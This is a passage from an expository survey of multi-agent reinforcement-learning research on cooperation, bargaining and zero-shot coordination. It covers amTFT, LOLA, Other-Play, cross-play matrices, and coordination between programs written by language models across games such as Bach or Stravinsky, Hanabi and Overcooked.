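Tit-for-tat is easy to define when one action is called "defect". It is harder in a game where agents move around a grid and no single step is a betrayal. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, developed a version for such games, which they call approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. It works like this:

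1. Before the game, the designer trains one pair of policies to maximize the sum of both players' rewards and another pair in which each player maximizes its own. These serve as the agent's cooperative and punishing policies.
2. During the game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each move by its partner, it estimates how much more the partner stands to gain from that move than from the one the cooperative policy prescribes.
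3. It keeps a running total of these gains. If the total passes a threshold, it switches to the punishing policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
4. It then clears the total and goes back to cooperating.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT on a grid game with red and blue coins, usually called the Coin Game. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. The players' combined score is highest when each takes only coins of its own color. Pairs of amTFT agents averaged 63 points each, almost as many as unconditional cooperators (68) and far more than selfish agents (2). The amTFT agents were also much harder to exploit than unconditional cooperators. Against a selfish agent, an unconditional cooperator scored 58 points fewer than it would have by playing selfishly, and an amTFT agent scored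 16 fewer.

Lerer and Peysakhovich state explicitly that their method assumes all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the total in the same way. They write that if this assumption fails, the agents must also settle how to split the gains, and they leave that problem to other researchers. They add that a designer could replace the sum of rewards with a different goal and use the rest of the method unchanged.

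Stastny and colleagues trained some amTFT agents to maximize the sum of rewards and others to maximize an "inequity-averse" welfare function, which is the sum minus a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where the payoffs are (4,1) for Bach and (2,2) for Stravinsky, the first kind of agent aims for Bach. The second aims for Stravinsky if the penalty is heavy enough. They explain that these two functions were convenient because standard reinforcement learning can maximize both. Their experiments leave out the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, which are harder to train for.

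### The four games

| Game | Social dilemma? | Asymmetric bargaining problem? |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma** | Yes | No |
| **Coin Game** | Yes | No |
| **Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky** | No | Yes |
| **Bargaining Coin Game** | Yes | Yes |

Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky is useful here because neither player can gain by miscoordinating. If two trained agents keep miscoordinating, they have failed to settle on the same equilibrium, and the reason can't be greed, at least not in the sense of cheating on an agreement.

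Stastny and colleagues' bargaining Coin Game adds the temptation to defect. Two coins appear on the grid at a time. Both players must step onto the "Cooperation coin" together to collect it, while only the player of the matching color can collect the "Disagreement coin". The players get the largest total payoff by always taking the Cooperation coin, but one of them benefits more than the other. A welfare function that gives weight to equality would let the worse-off player take a Disagreement coin now and then without retaliation, but a partner that maximizes the total would see this as cheating.

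### A score that accepts more than one right answer

Average payoffs are hard to compare across games with different stakes, and ranking outcomes by one welfare function would decide in advance which agents were right. Stastny and colleagues therefore score each outcome by every welfare function used in that game's experiments and keep the highest result:

score = the largest value, over the welfare functions *w*, of (*w* of the outcome − *w* of failure) ÷ (best possible *w* − *w* of failure)

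"Failure" means a fixed outcome that represents the breakdown of cooperation, such as (0,0) in Bach or Stravinsky. Always choosing Bach scores 1 because it gives the highest possible total, 5. Always choosing Stravinsky gives only 4/5 of that total, but it also scores 1 because it is the best outcome under the inequity-averse function. Never meeting scores 0.

The score depends on which welfare functions are on the list. Taking turns between the concerts gives average payoffs of (3,1.5), which the Nash rule would select. Their sum is 90% of the largest total, so turn-taking can score lower than either outcome it alternates between. The score also doesn't measure which agent gave way, so an agent that always yields to its partner's preferred rule helps produce a perfect score of 1.

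The paper's appendix sets the failure payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma at (−3,−3), although mutual defection gives (−2,−2) in the draft. If the actual payoff were −2, two agents that always defected would score 0.5. The discrepancy matters little for the comparison because the agents cooperated.

### Results

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. With LOLA in the Prisoner's Dilemma, every pair did. Performance in the two bargaining problems fell slightly when independently trained agents had the same welfare function, and sharply when they had different ones. The draft gives the average payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky, based on 40 training runs:

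| Agents | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **LOLA** | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| **amTFT, both maximizing the sum** | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| **amTFT, both inequity-averse** | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| **amTFT, one of each** | – | 0.00, 0.00 |

In cross-play, the LOLA agents did worse than two people who chose concerts by tossing separate coins, who would meet half the time and average 1.5 and 0.75. In self-play, nearly every pair found an efficient arrangement. Some always went to Bach, some always went to Stravinsky, and some took turns. These were the simplest patterns open to agents that remember one round, and different training runs arrived at different ones. The draft suggests that LOLA agents punish departures from their own pattern, as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and so punish partners who learned a different one.

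Two amTFT agents with different welfare functions never chose the same concert, whichever player had which function. One kept going to Bach and the other to Stravinsky. Neither punished the other, because amTFT punishes moves that benefit the partner at the agent's expense. When player B goes to Stravinsky alone, B gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by joining the other player at Bach, so B has gained nothing that would trigger punishment. The agents had no way to respond to a partner that was neither cooperating nor cheating.

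Results in the bargaining Coin Game are less uniform. In cross-play, amTFT agents scored 0.82 if both maximized the sum of payoffs and 0.95 if both were inequity-averse. Pairs with different welfare functions scored either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which function. A likely explanation is that the clash is serious only when each function favors the agent that holds it. If the player who gains less from Cooperation coins is inequity-averse, it takes Disagreement coins, and a partner that maximizes the sum punishes it. If the functions are swapped, the disadvantaged player doesn't take Disagreement coins, though its partner would have tolerated it. In Bach or Stravinsky, swapping the functions doesn't avoid the clash.

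The LOLA results for the bargaining Coin Game provide little evidence about conflicts between ideas of fairness. Nearly all the trained pairs ended close to the egalitarian outcome, and Stastny and colleagues labelled those slightly nearer to the largest total payoff "utilitarian" for comparison. They also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins competently.

They also discarded amTFT runs in which agents trained to maximize the sum in Bach or Stravinsky had settled on Stravinsky instead of Bach. A careful developer would probably do the same, since the fault shows up in self-play. But the figures for "same welfare function" therefore describe only agents that had learned the function. Two firms that agreed on a welfare function but didn't check whether their agents had learned it could do worse.

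### Unfairness or plain miscoordination?

Disagreement about fairness doesn't explain all of these failures. Having several equilibria is enough to cause failure if separate training runs settle on different ones and the agents can't adjust afterwards. Stastny and colleagues remark that unmodified LOLA would also fail in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where a fair coin toss between the two equilibria is optimal under every impartial welfare function.

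LOLA can fail even when the players' interests are identical. *Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation* (2023) analyzes a game in which two agents share a reward for choosing the same action and a penalty for choosing different ones. If the difference between reward and penalty exceeds 1/(4η), where η is the size of the learning step that each agent expects from the other, LOLA agents can get stuck on different actions, which never happens to naive learners. Like failure in cross-play, this has nothing to do with fairness, but it happens while the agents are training together.

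The amTFT results separate the causes better. Moving from self-play to cross-play with the same welfare function (the sum) reduced the combined payoff in Bach or Stravinsky from 4.98 to 4.84. Changing one agent's welfare function then reduced it to 0, so almost the entire loss came from the difference in welfare functions. But this result was nearly guaranteed once one agent was fixed on Bach and the other on Stravinsky. The experiment shows that agents can behave well in a social dilemma and still fail completely in a bargaining problem. It doesn't measure how often independently built agents would have such incompatible welfare functions.

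### Agents that can change their norm

Stastny and colleagues propose "norm-adaptive" agents, which can follow more than one norm (a rule of behavior with a sanction for breaking it) and choose between them based on what has happened so far.

Their example is a modified amTFT that has a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner departs from the expected behavior, the agent checks whether the partner is following another function on the list. If so, the agent draws again from the list and uses the function it draws. Otherwise, it treats the departure as defection and punishes it.

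Random redrawing leads to agreement quickly when the list is short. If both agents accept the same two functions and redraw with equal chances after every mismatch, each draw has a 50% chance of matching, so they have one mismatch on average before they agree. Coordination in Bach or Stravinsky failed only when the agents' lists had no function in common.

Letting agents accept both functions greatly raised the lowest scores in the bargaining Coin Game. A pair in which the first agent maximized the sum and the second was inequity-averse scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.91 when only the first agent accepted both functions, to 0.69 when only the second did, and to 0.91 when both did. But this flexibility lowered the score when agents already agreed. Two agents that maximized the sum scored 0.82, and the score fell to 0.69 when one of them also accepted the inequity-averse function, perhaps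 because that agent sometimes started with the wrong function.

The method depends on which functions the designer lists. An agent whose list has only the other two functions might mistake a partner that follows the Nash rule, or takes turns, for a defector. A longer list would help but would give the agents more to search through. Stastny and colleagues suggest first trying the functions that the partner is most likely to use.

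### Why flexibility invites exploitation

An agent that accepts both functions will follow the inequity-averse one if its partner accepts nothing else, so a partner that knows this has a reason to accept only that function. The draft shows the problem with a simple protocol for Bach or Stravinsky. The agents announce which functions they accept, then pick one at random from those they have in common. If they have none in common, each uses its own favorite. "Insists" below means that the agent accepts only the function that favors it, which is the sum for A and the inequity-averse function for B.

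| | B insists | B accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If B is flexible, A gets 4 by insisting and 3 by being flexible. If A is flexible, B gets 2 by insisting and 1.5 by being flexible. Both agents therefore have a reason to deviate from mutual flexibility, so it is not an equilibrium. In each of the two equilibria without randomization, one agent insists and the other is flexible. Each agent prefers to be the one that insists, so choosing how flexible to be is another bargaining problem.

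In another equilibrium, each side insists with probability 1/3. Both insist one time in nine and get nothing, and the average payoffs are about 2.67 for A and 1.33 for B, less than each would get if both were always flexible. The draft contrasts this with a pure coordination game, where accepting every action is always at least as good as insisting on one, so a developer has no reason to build a stubborn agent.

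Stastny and colleagues prove a limit on how well even a cleverer agent can avoid being exploited while still cooperating with everyone. Suppose A follows its part of an equilibrium with payoffs (4,1), and B follows its part of one with payoffs (2,2). A can't get more than 2 against this B, because otherwise A would gain by deviating from the (2,2) equilibrium, so (2,2) wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, B can't get more than 1. They can get at most (2,1), the same as if they met at each concert a third of the time and missed each other the remaining third. An agent that reliably does better against such partners must give up its equilibrium policy, and another agent can take advantage of that. The limit applies even if the agents can communicate.

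Developers face similar incentives when they choose training methods. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) compares LOLA with SOS, a method designed to avoid some of LOLA's failures. In a game where LOLA agents each push ahead, expecting the other to back down, two SOS agents do better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploits an SOS agent. The developers' choice between the methods is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma in which LOLA is the selfish option. If they can't coordinate, competition could lead them to deploy the more aggressive agents.

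### What later work has tested

Later experiments complicate the claim that independently trained agents reliably cooperate in social dilemmas. Stastny and colleagues paired agents from different runs of the same method. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) pairs agents trained with different methods that, like LOLA, try to influence how a partner learns or behaves. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, SHAPER agents averaged 16.5 points when paired with other SHAPER agents, and M-FOS agents averaged 16.3 when paired with other M-FOS agents. When SHAPER agents were paired with M-FOS agents, they averaged 7.3 and 5.1 points, respectively. These averages cover only five random starts, but they suggest that agents may learn incompatible ways of cooperating even when the cooperative outcome is obvious.

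Research on training methods has mostly used social dilemmas, even when the games look like negotiations. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, prove that LOLA, under certain conditions, works by the same mechanism as their simpler method. Their method makes an agent favor moves that help its partner when their past interaction has gone well for the agent, and avoid such moves when it has gone badly. They test it on a game of dividing items. The original game paid nothing if the players failed to agree, but in their version the players cannot fail to agree. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, use the same method to train language models. In their game, if the players' demands for an item add up to more than the supply, each player gets a share in proportion to its demand.

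Suppose a hat is worth 10 to A and 1 to B, and a book is worth 1 to A and 10 to B. If each asks only for the item it values more, both get 10. If A asks for everything while B asks only for the book, A gets the hat and half the book, worth 10.5, and B gets 5. If both ask for everything, each gets half of each item, worth 5.5. Each agent always does better by asking for more, but both do worse if both do it, which makes this a social dilemma. It also has an obvious solution, because each item should go to whoever values it more.

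Piche and colleagues say that the rule removes the need for explicit agreement and lets the agents learn something from every round. That makes sense for training, but the rule also removes what makes bargaining hard, since two incompatible demands no longer leave both sides with nothing. The results extend the older findings about social dilemmas to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning made several models greedy in all three games, while Duque and colleagues' method produced agents that cooperated and still resisted exploitation. The results don't show whether agents trained this way by different developers would agree on a split when agreement was required.

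Two other papers come closer to testing a conflict over terms, but neither repeats the full comparison. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) includes repeated Chicken, in which each player wants the other to swerve, but it trains one agent to influence a learning opponent and doesn't test what happens when two agents trained with incompatible principles meet. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a benchmark suite, includes a repeated Bach or Stravinsky game with scripted partners, such as one that always picks Bach and one that takes turns. An agent can succeed there by adapting to a partner that isn't also adapting to it.

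Language models from different developers may share conventions because they learned from similar text. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how pairs of different models played four games. All pairs of models with at least 32 billion parameters cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Pairs that included a model with 8 billion parameters fell into mutual defection, and they also failed to take turns in a game like Bach or Stravinsky. Because these pairs failed in both games, they aren't examples of agents that cooperate in a dilemma but can't agree on terms. The small model may have failed to take turns because of limited ability, since it also had difficulty with copies of itself. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), by contrast, a model that was among the best at reaching agreements with itself ranked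 lower when paired with other models.

The original experiments had two players, small neural networks and no communication. Agents that could talk might well avoid some of the failures, for instance by announcing which concert they were going to. But each agent knew both players' payoffs exactly, which made its task easier than most negotiations. Real parties often don't know what the other side wants, and may have reasons to misrepresent what they want. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that even complete openness about payoffs wouldn't be enough, since one side could consider the Nash solution fair and the other the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

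Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to discuss which principles they should use. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) takes up a similar idea, giving language models opposing ethical frameworks from philosophical texts and having them deliberate over how to divide resources. It attributes the lack of a universally fair consensus to Arrow's theorem, which limits how individual rankings can be combined into a collective one, and concludes that better training can't remove the problem. That seems too pessimistic if the aim is only to reach a deal, because two agents can accept the same contract without agreeing that it is the fairest one, just as the friends can go to a concert together and still disagree about whose turn it was.

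## What does pairing independently trained agents reveal?

Self-play can't distinguish a good strategy from an arbitrary habit that both copies of an agent share. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, give the example of two chess players greeting each other, one with a handshake and the other with a fist bump. Suppose both players gain 1 point if their greetings match and lose 1 point if they don't. Agents that learn to shake hands each score 1 in self-play, and so do agents that learn to fist bump. The mismatch shows up only when an agent from one training run is paired with an agent from the other, and each scores -1.

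In the Bach or Stravinsky experiments, cross-play exposed clashes between agents whose interests also conflicted. Most cross-play research, however, is about games like the greeting, where all players receive the same reward. It focuses on zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with a partner without having trained or practiced together. In the standard setup, developers may agree in advance on a general training method, but not on how to play a particular game.

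### The cross-play matrix

To measure the problem, researchers train agents several times with the same method and change only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They then pair every run with every other run. Let *J*(*i*, *j*) be the average score when an agent from run *i* takes the first role and an agent from run *j* takes the second. The scores from *S* runs fill a table with *S* rows and *S* columns, with self-play on the diagonal and cross-play everywhere else:

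self-play average = (1/*S*) × the sum of *J*(*i*, *i*) over all runs

cross-play average = 1/(*S*(*S* − 1)) × the sum of *J*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*

Suppose that three training runs of the greeting game produce two agents that shake hands and one that bumps fists:

| | Run 1 (handshake) | Run 2 (handshake) | Run 3 (fist bump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (handshake)** | 1 | 1 | −1 |
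| **Run 2 (handshake)** | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Run 3 (fist bump)** | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The diagonal averages 1. The other six cells contain two 1s and four −1s, so they average −1/3, and the gap between self-play and cross-play is 4/3. Three runs are too few for a reliable estimate. If each run picks a greeting at random, all three pick the same one a quarter of the time, and the gap is then zero even though nothing in the training method prevents a clash.

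A gap can also appear when no conventions clash. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights a numbered bulb, and the number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always work out which animal she saw. Agents trained in self-play still fail with new partners, because each Bob has learned about only the few bulbs that its own Alice tends to light. A Bob trained with an Alice that presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with every partner.

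Gessler and colleagues found the same weakness in Overcooked, a cooking game widely used to test coordination with people. In one kitchen, agents averaged 163 points in self-play and 59 in cross-play. The researchers then started training episodes from situations that arise when agents from different training runs play together. The averages rose to 184 and 140, although each agent still trained only with itself. Most of the original gap therefore came from agents facing unfamiliar situations, which is more a problem of general competence than of coordination.

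### Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a training method for cases where conventions clash. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The levers have no labels, so nothing distinguishes the nine better ones from each other.

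Agents trained in self-play learn to pull one particular 1-point lever and score 1. Agents from different runs agree on that lever only one time in nine, so they average about 0.11. Two strangers do much better by both pulling the 0.9 lever, which is the only one they can both identify. Other-Play finds this solution as follows:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are relabelings of its actions and situations that leave the game unchanged. Any shuffle of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry. A shuffle that moves the 0.9 lever isn't, because it changes the payoffs.
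2. In each training episode, the method applies a randomly chosen symmetry to the partner's policy.
3. The agent learns the policy with the highest average score against these relabeled partners. In symbols, it maximizes the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ, where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies.

With Other-Play, an agent that pulls a 1-point lever during training averages only 0.11 points, because its partner's choice is equally likely to land on any of the nine 1-point levers. Pulling the 0.9-point lever still earns 0.9, so the agent learns to pull that one. Hu and colleagues prove that if one developer uses Other-Play, the other can't get a higher expected score by using any other method.

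The paper also tests Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own, so they depend on a limited supply of hints. Swapping the colors of the cards leaves the game unchanged, and Other-Play uses this symmetry in training. Agents trained with a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pairing, an agent hinted a particular color to mean that its partner should discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second. Other-Play raised the average for agents paired with each other to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with an extra training task about which cards are playable. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

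Removing the symmetries doesn't always leave a single answer. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a lever game with two rounds. The players choose at random in round one. If they match, both can repeat their choice in round two or both can switch to the other lever. Either plan works perfectly when both players follow it, but a player who repeats won't match one who switches. Other-Play provides no way to choose between the plans, because relabeling the levers affects neither.

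The designer also has to know the symmetries in advance. Muglich and colleagues avoid this by having the computer learn a wider class of transformations. These need only turn the best self-play strategies into others that score equally well. In one example, two agents can earn a point now by both choosing one action, or a point later by both choosing the other. Other-Play would not count swapping the actions as a symmetry, because the swap changes the game. But the two plans are worth the same, so agents trained separately could easily choose different ones. Training with the wider class improved coordination between independently trained agents.

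### Does it matter who writes the code?

Agents that differ only in their random seed are fairly similar. Two companies that agreed to use Other-Play would still write their own software, and small programming choices can greatly affect what reinforcement learning produces. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether such choices matter in Yokai, a cooperative card game that requires memory and attention to a partner's moves.

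Researchers made 22 implementations of Other-Play by varying details such as the type of neural network and the learning-rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds, for a total of 176 policies. They discarded 11 implementations that averaged under 5 points in self-play, so that incompetence wouldn't be mistaken for a failure to coordinate. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 points (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) when paired with an agent from another seed of the same implementation, and 4.85 points (4.75 to 4.94) when paired with an agent from a different implementation.

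Different seeds therefore seem to be a reasonable substitute for different implementations, though the evidence comes from one game, one base learning algorithm and one coordination method. The intervals are also too wide to rule out a difference of a few tenths of a point. One team produced all the variants by changing settings, and separate companies might interpret the same description of Other-Play in more surprising ways.

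### Language models that write their own players

Language models might seem well placed to coordinate with strangers, since they have all read about the same human conventions. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that they often couldn't do it even in very simple games. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or leave it off to inform Bob, who gains 10 points for both of them by guessing the animal and loses 10 by getting it wrong. Alice can instead pay 5 points to remove the wall between them, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees a total of 5. (Each player can also end the game for a point or less.)

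A pair that shares a code for the light scores 10 every time. Strangers have no reason to expect the same code and average 0 if they guess, so they should remove the wall. Hayler and colleagues asked five models to write programs that play both roles, and told them that the programs would be paired with independently written ones. The programs averaged 9.75 with themselves, 2.41 with programs by the same model and −0.51 with programs by other models. When the models played directly, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, recognized that the choice of code was arbitrary but still used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog.

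A short instruction to avoid any convention that could be replaced with an equivalent one largely fixed the problem. It raised the average score between programs by different models from −0.51 to 4.46. But the instruction lowered scores in a ten-round version, where players have time to establish a code. Two models that had averaged 83 and 96 points in direct play fell to 50 because they took the safe option in every round.

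Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of trials with more reasoning, up from 0%, but GPT-5.6 Sol never got above 11%. Hayler and colleagues concluded that greater capability doesn't reliably improve coordination with strangers.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026) revisited this finding with stronger models and a different procedure. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it edit files and run programs. Each agent had two hours to write, test and revise a program that plays a game. It was told that the program would play with independently written partners, but it could test the program only in self-play and had no access to the internet or the game's source code. The researchers repeated this six times per model, each time with an empty workspace and a reworded prompt, and then paired the finished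 programs.

One of their tests was Overcooked V2, the harder version of the cooking game that Gessler and colleagues built after finding the faults in the original. Two cooks earn points together for delivering the right dish, but in the new kitchens only one of them can see the recipe. In the "Grounded" kitchens, that cook can pay to show the recipe to the other. In the "Demo Cook" kitchens, the cook can convey it by putting the right ingredients in the pot. The "Test-time" kitchens offer neither option, so the cooks have to develop a code during the game by observing which deliveries succeed. Self-play scores are in parentheses:

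| Kitchen | Best older method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demo Cook, simple** | 112 (170) | 191 (198) | 196 (200) |
| **Demo Cook, wide** | 62 (162) | 211 (213) | 203 (212) |
| **Grounded, simple** | 46 (64) | 137 (138) | 134 (134) |
| **Grounded, ring** | 83 (82) | 150 (152) | 130 (158) |
| **Test-time, simple** | 7 (4) | 155 (161) | 172 (174) |
| **Test-time, wide** | 23 (95) | 177 (214) | 218 (231) |

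Each row shows the older method with the highest cross-play score. Ordinary self-play did far worse. In the last kitchen, it scored 194 points in self-play and −30 in cross-play. The coding agents' results in that kitchen are the most impressive in the table, because no fixed strategy works there with every partner. Their programs signalled a code, detected when the partner wasn't following it, and tried to establish another.

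The coding agents also beat the older methods in all three versions of Yokai. In the version where players must remember nine cards, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 in cross-play and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 6.5, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people in an earlier study. The best older method scored 0.3 in both self-play and cross-play, so a small gap between the two doesn't indicate good cooperation unless the scores are also high.

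In Hanabi, the older methods remained ahead. In cross-play, the best of them averaged 24.43 between its own training runs, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 19.50. The order reversed when the partner was Will-Hanabi, a bot that hobbyists programmed to follow conventions popular among human players. The same older method scored only 4.41 with this bot, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87, or 20.25 if the model had read a description of the conventions before writing the programs. Chirra and colleagues then trained neural networks to imitate GPT-6 Astra's programs while also learning from self-play. These hybrids averaged 24.14 in cross-play and 21.97 with the bot.

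Programs written by different models also worked together. In the Overcooked V2 and Yokai tests, they scored higher when paired with each other than agents from separate training runs of the best older method did.

The models might have done well because they had read about these games during training. Chirra and colleagues tested this by asking them about the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens or describe what makes them difficult, though its programs beat every older method in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six, but no model could draw a kitchen's layout exactly. A model may use knowledge that it can't recite, so the results from two newly designed kitchens are probably better evidence. In one, ordinary self-play agents averaged 90 when paired with themselves and 31 when paired with each other, while GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 74 and 66. Chirra and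 colleagues acknowledge that the models' shared background may still help their programs settle on compatible conventions. People who coordinate with strangers also rely on what they have in common.

Stronger models and the chance to revise both seem to have contributed to the improvement over the earlier results. GPT-6 Astra beat the best older method in nine of ten settings even when it had to write its program in one attempt, and revision usually helped further. When Chirra and colleagues instead told models to maximize self-play scores, the more capable ones wrote programs with higher self-play scores and larger gaps. A gap can therefore reflect the developer's instructions as well as the model's ability.

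### Five ways for partners to differ

An "unfamiliar partner" can mean different things. The table below gives one example of each, including the clash between welfare functions that Stastny and colleagues produced.

| What differs | Game | Score without this difference | Score with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random seed** | Hanabi | 23.97 | 2.52 | Hu and colleagues |
| **Implementation** | Yokai | 4.89 | 4.85 | Wolski and colleagues |
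| **Algorithm** | Hanabi | 24.43 | 4.41 | Chirra and colleagues |
| **Model family** | Cat or dog | 10.00 | −1.63 | Hayler and colleagues |
| **Principle of fair division** | Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky (combined payoff) | 4.84 | 0 | Stastny and colleagues |

If agents can coordinate despite one kind of difference between them, that is only weak evidence that they can coordinate despite another. The Hanabi agents in the third row coordinated almost perfectly with agents trained from other random seeds but failed with a bot that used human conventions. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the programs in the fourth row and always chose the same code for the light. These programs worked well with each other but scored below zero with programs by other models.

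Only the last row involves a conflict of interest. In Hanabi, Yokai, Overcooked V2 and the cat-or-dog game, every player receives the same reward, so all players rank the outcomes in the same order. A player may fail to predict which good convention a partner will use, but wouldn't mind using it. Likewise, the chess players don't care whether they shake hands or bump fists, as long as they both do the same thing.

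If a method closes the gap in such games and keeps the scores high, its agents avoid conventions that a stranger couldn't guess, handle situations that their own habits would never produce, or work out the partner's convention during the game. Bargaining requires these abilities too. Two friends who can't predict each other will miss each other at the concert whether or not they disagree about the music, so a large gap in a shared-reward game is a bad sign for bargaining.

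A closed gap reveals much less about bargaining, because an agent loses nothing by giving way when rewards are shared, so these games can't show whether it would hold out if it had a reason to. An agent that quickly identifies and adopts its partner's convention is close to ideal in Overcooked V2, but in Bach or Stravinsky it would let a stubborn partner choose the concert every time. As with the norm-adaptive agents, this gives developers a reason to build agents that hold out. Two such agents could end up with nothing in Bach or Stravinsky, even if both had perfect records in Overcooked V2.

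Using a bargaining game isn't enough either if all the partners follow the same principle. Stastny and colleagues' inequity-averse agents showed no gap between self-play and cross-play with each other, but failed completely with agents that maximized the sum of payoffs. Cross-play can only reveal disagreements among the agents that researchers include.

When players' payoffs differ, as in a bargaining game, each cell of the matrix needs a payoff for each player, rather than the one number that is enough for a shared reward. Otherwise, the combined score can look good even when one agent always gives way.

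### Could symmetry settle an asymmetric bargain?

Other-Play keeps agents from choosing between options that differ only in name. The Other-Play experiments above don't test whether this could also help agents agree on a division, but the concert games show what would probably happen.

In symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the payoffs are (3,2) if both friends choose Bach and (2,3) if both choose Stravinsky. Swapping the concerts and the players together is a symmetry of the game, but swapping only the concerts is not, since A prefers Bach. Muglich and colleagues note that the formal definition of symmetry can include exchanges of players. A strategy that respects this symmetry makes each friend choose their own favorite with the same probability *p*. Each then expects 3*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 5*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 1.25 when *p* = 1/2. That is half of the 2.5 each would expect if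 a shared coin flip decided the concert.

Both players choosing at random also isn't an equilibrium. If B chooses at random, A can raise its own payoff from 1.25 to 1.5 by always going to Bach. Hu and colleagues' proof that no player gains by abandoning Other-Play assumes a shared reward, so it doesn't hold when each player has its own.

If the friends meet repeatedly, they can use their first lucky match as the coin toss and alternate between the concerts from then on. They can also keep going to the concert where they first matched. Both rules treat the friends equally, since the first match was equally likely to favor either one. But a friend who alternates will miss a friend who stays, as in the lever game with two rounds.

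Other-Play doesn't help in the asymmetric version. Swapping the concerts' names or the players can't turn Bach's payoffs of (4,1) into Stravinsky's (2,2), so the only symmetry is to leave everything as it is. Muglich and colleagues point out that Other-Play is then the same as self-play. Asymmetry was useful in the lever game because it made one lever stand out, but here it makes both concerts stand out, Bach for its larger total and Stravinsky for its equal payoffs.

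A developer could restore the symmetry by halving A's payoffs, as Nash's approach allows, and a fair coin would again look like the obvious answer. But that means choosing Nash's approach over the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, which don't allow such rescaling. Rescaling also fails if A gets 1 point when the friends don't meet, because the gains over disagreement are then (3,1) and (1,2), and no choice of units makes those symmetric.

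The wider class of symmetries that Muglich and colleagues propose has a similar difficulty. It treats strategies as interchangeable when they are equally good, but in a bargaining problem, whether they are equally good depends on the welfare function. For example, Bach and Stravinsky are interchangeable if the welfare function is the product of the payoffs, but not if it is the sum.

Agents must also agree on which game they are playing before they can agree on its symmetries. Standard zero-shot coordination assumes that the game is common knowledge, an assumption that *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) tries to relax. The assumption is especially doubtful in negotiations, where payoffs are often private.

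Written conventions look more promising than symmetry because they worked well in Hanabi and the cat-or-dog game, but in some games developers would have to bargain over which conventions to use. In Hanabi, no player has a reason to object to a sensible set of conventions. Developers could instruct all their agents to maximize the product of the two sides' gains and to obey a shared coin, but in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, A's developer would prefer that agents maximize the sum, and B's developer would prefer that they help the worse-off player.

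## How much conflict over division do reinforcement-learning benchmarks contain?

A test can reveal a clash between two developers' ideas of a good agreement only if the players want different agreements. Most standard tests for reinforcement-learning agents focus on a different problem, the temptation to enjoy a shared benefit without contributing to it. These tests are small video games in which players pick apples, clean a river or mine ore. Some also contain a conflict over division, but their scores mostly don't record how the players settle it.

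### Sequential social dilemmas

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates by making a single move. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea of a social dilemma to games where cooperation takes many small decisions over time, as it does for a fishing crew over a season. The paper classifies whole policies, rather than single actions, as cooperative or defecting.

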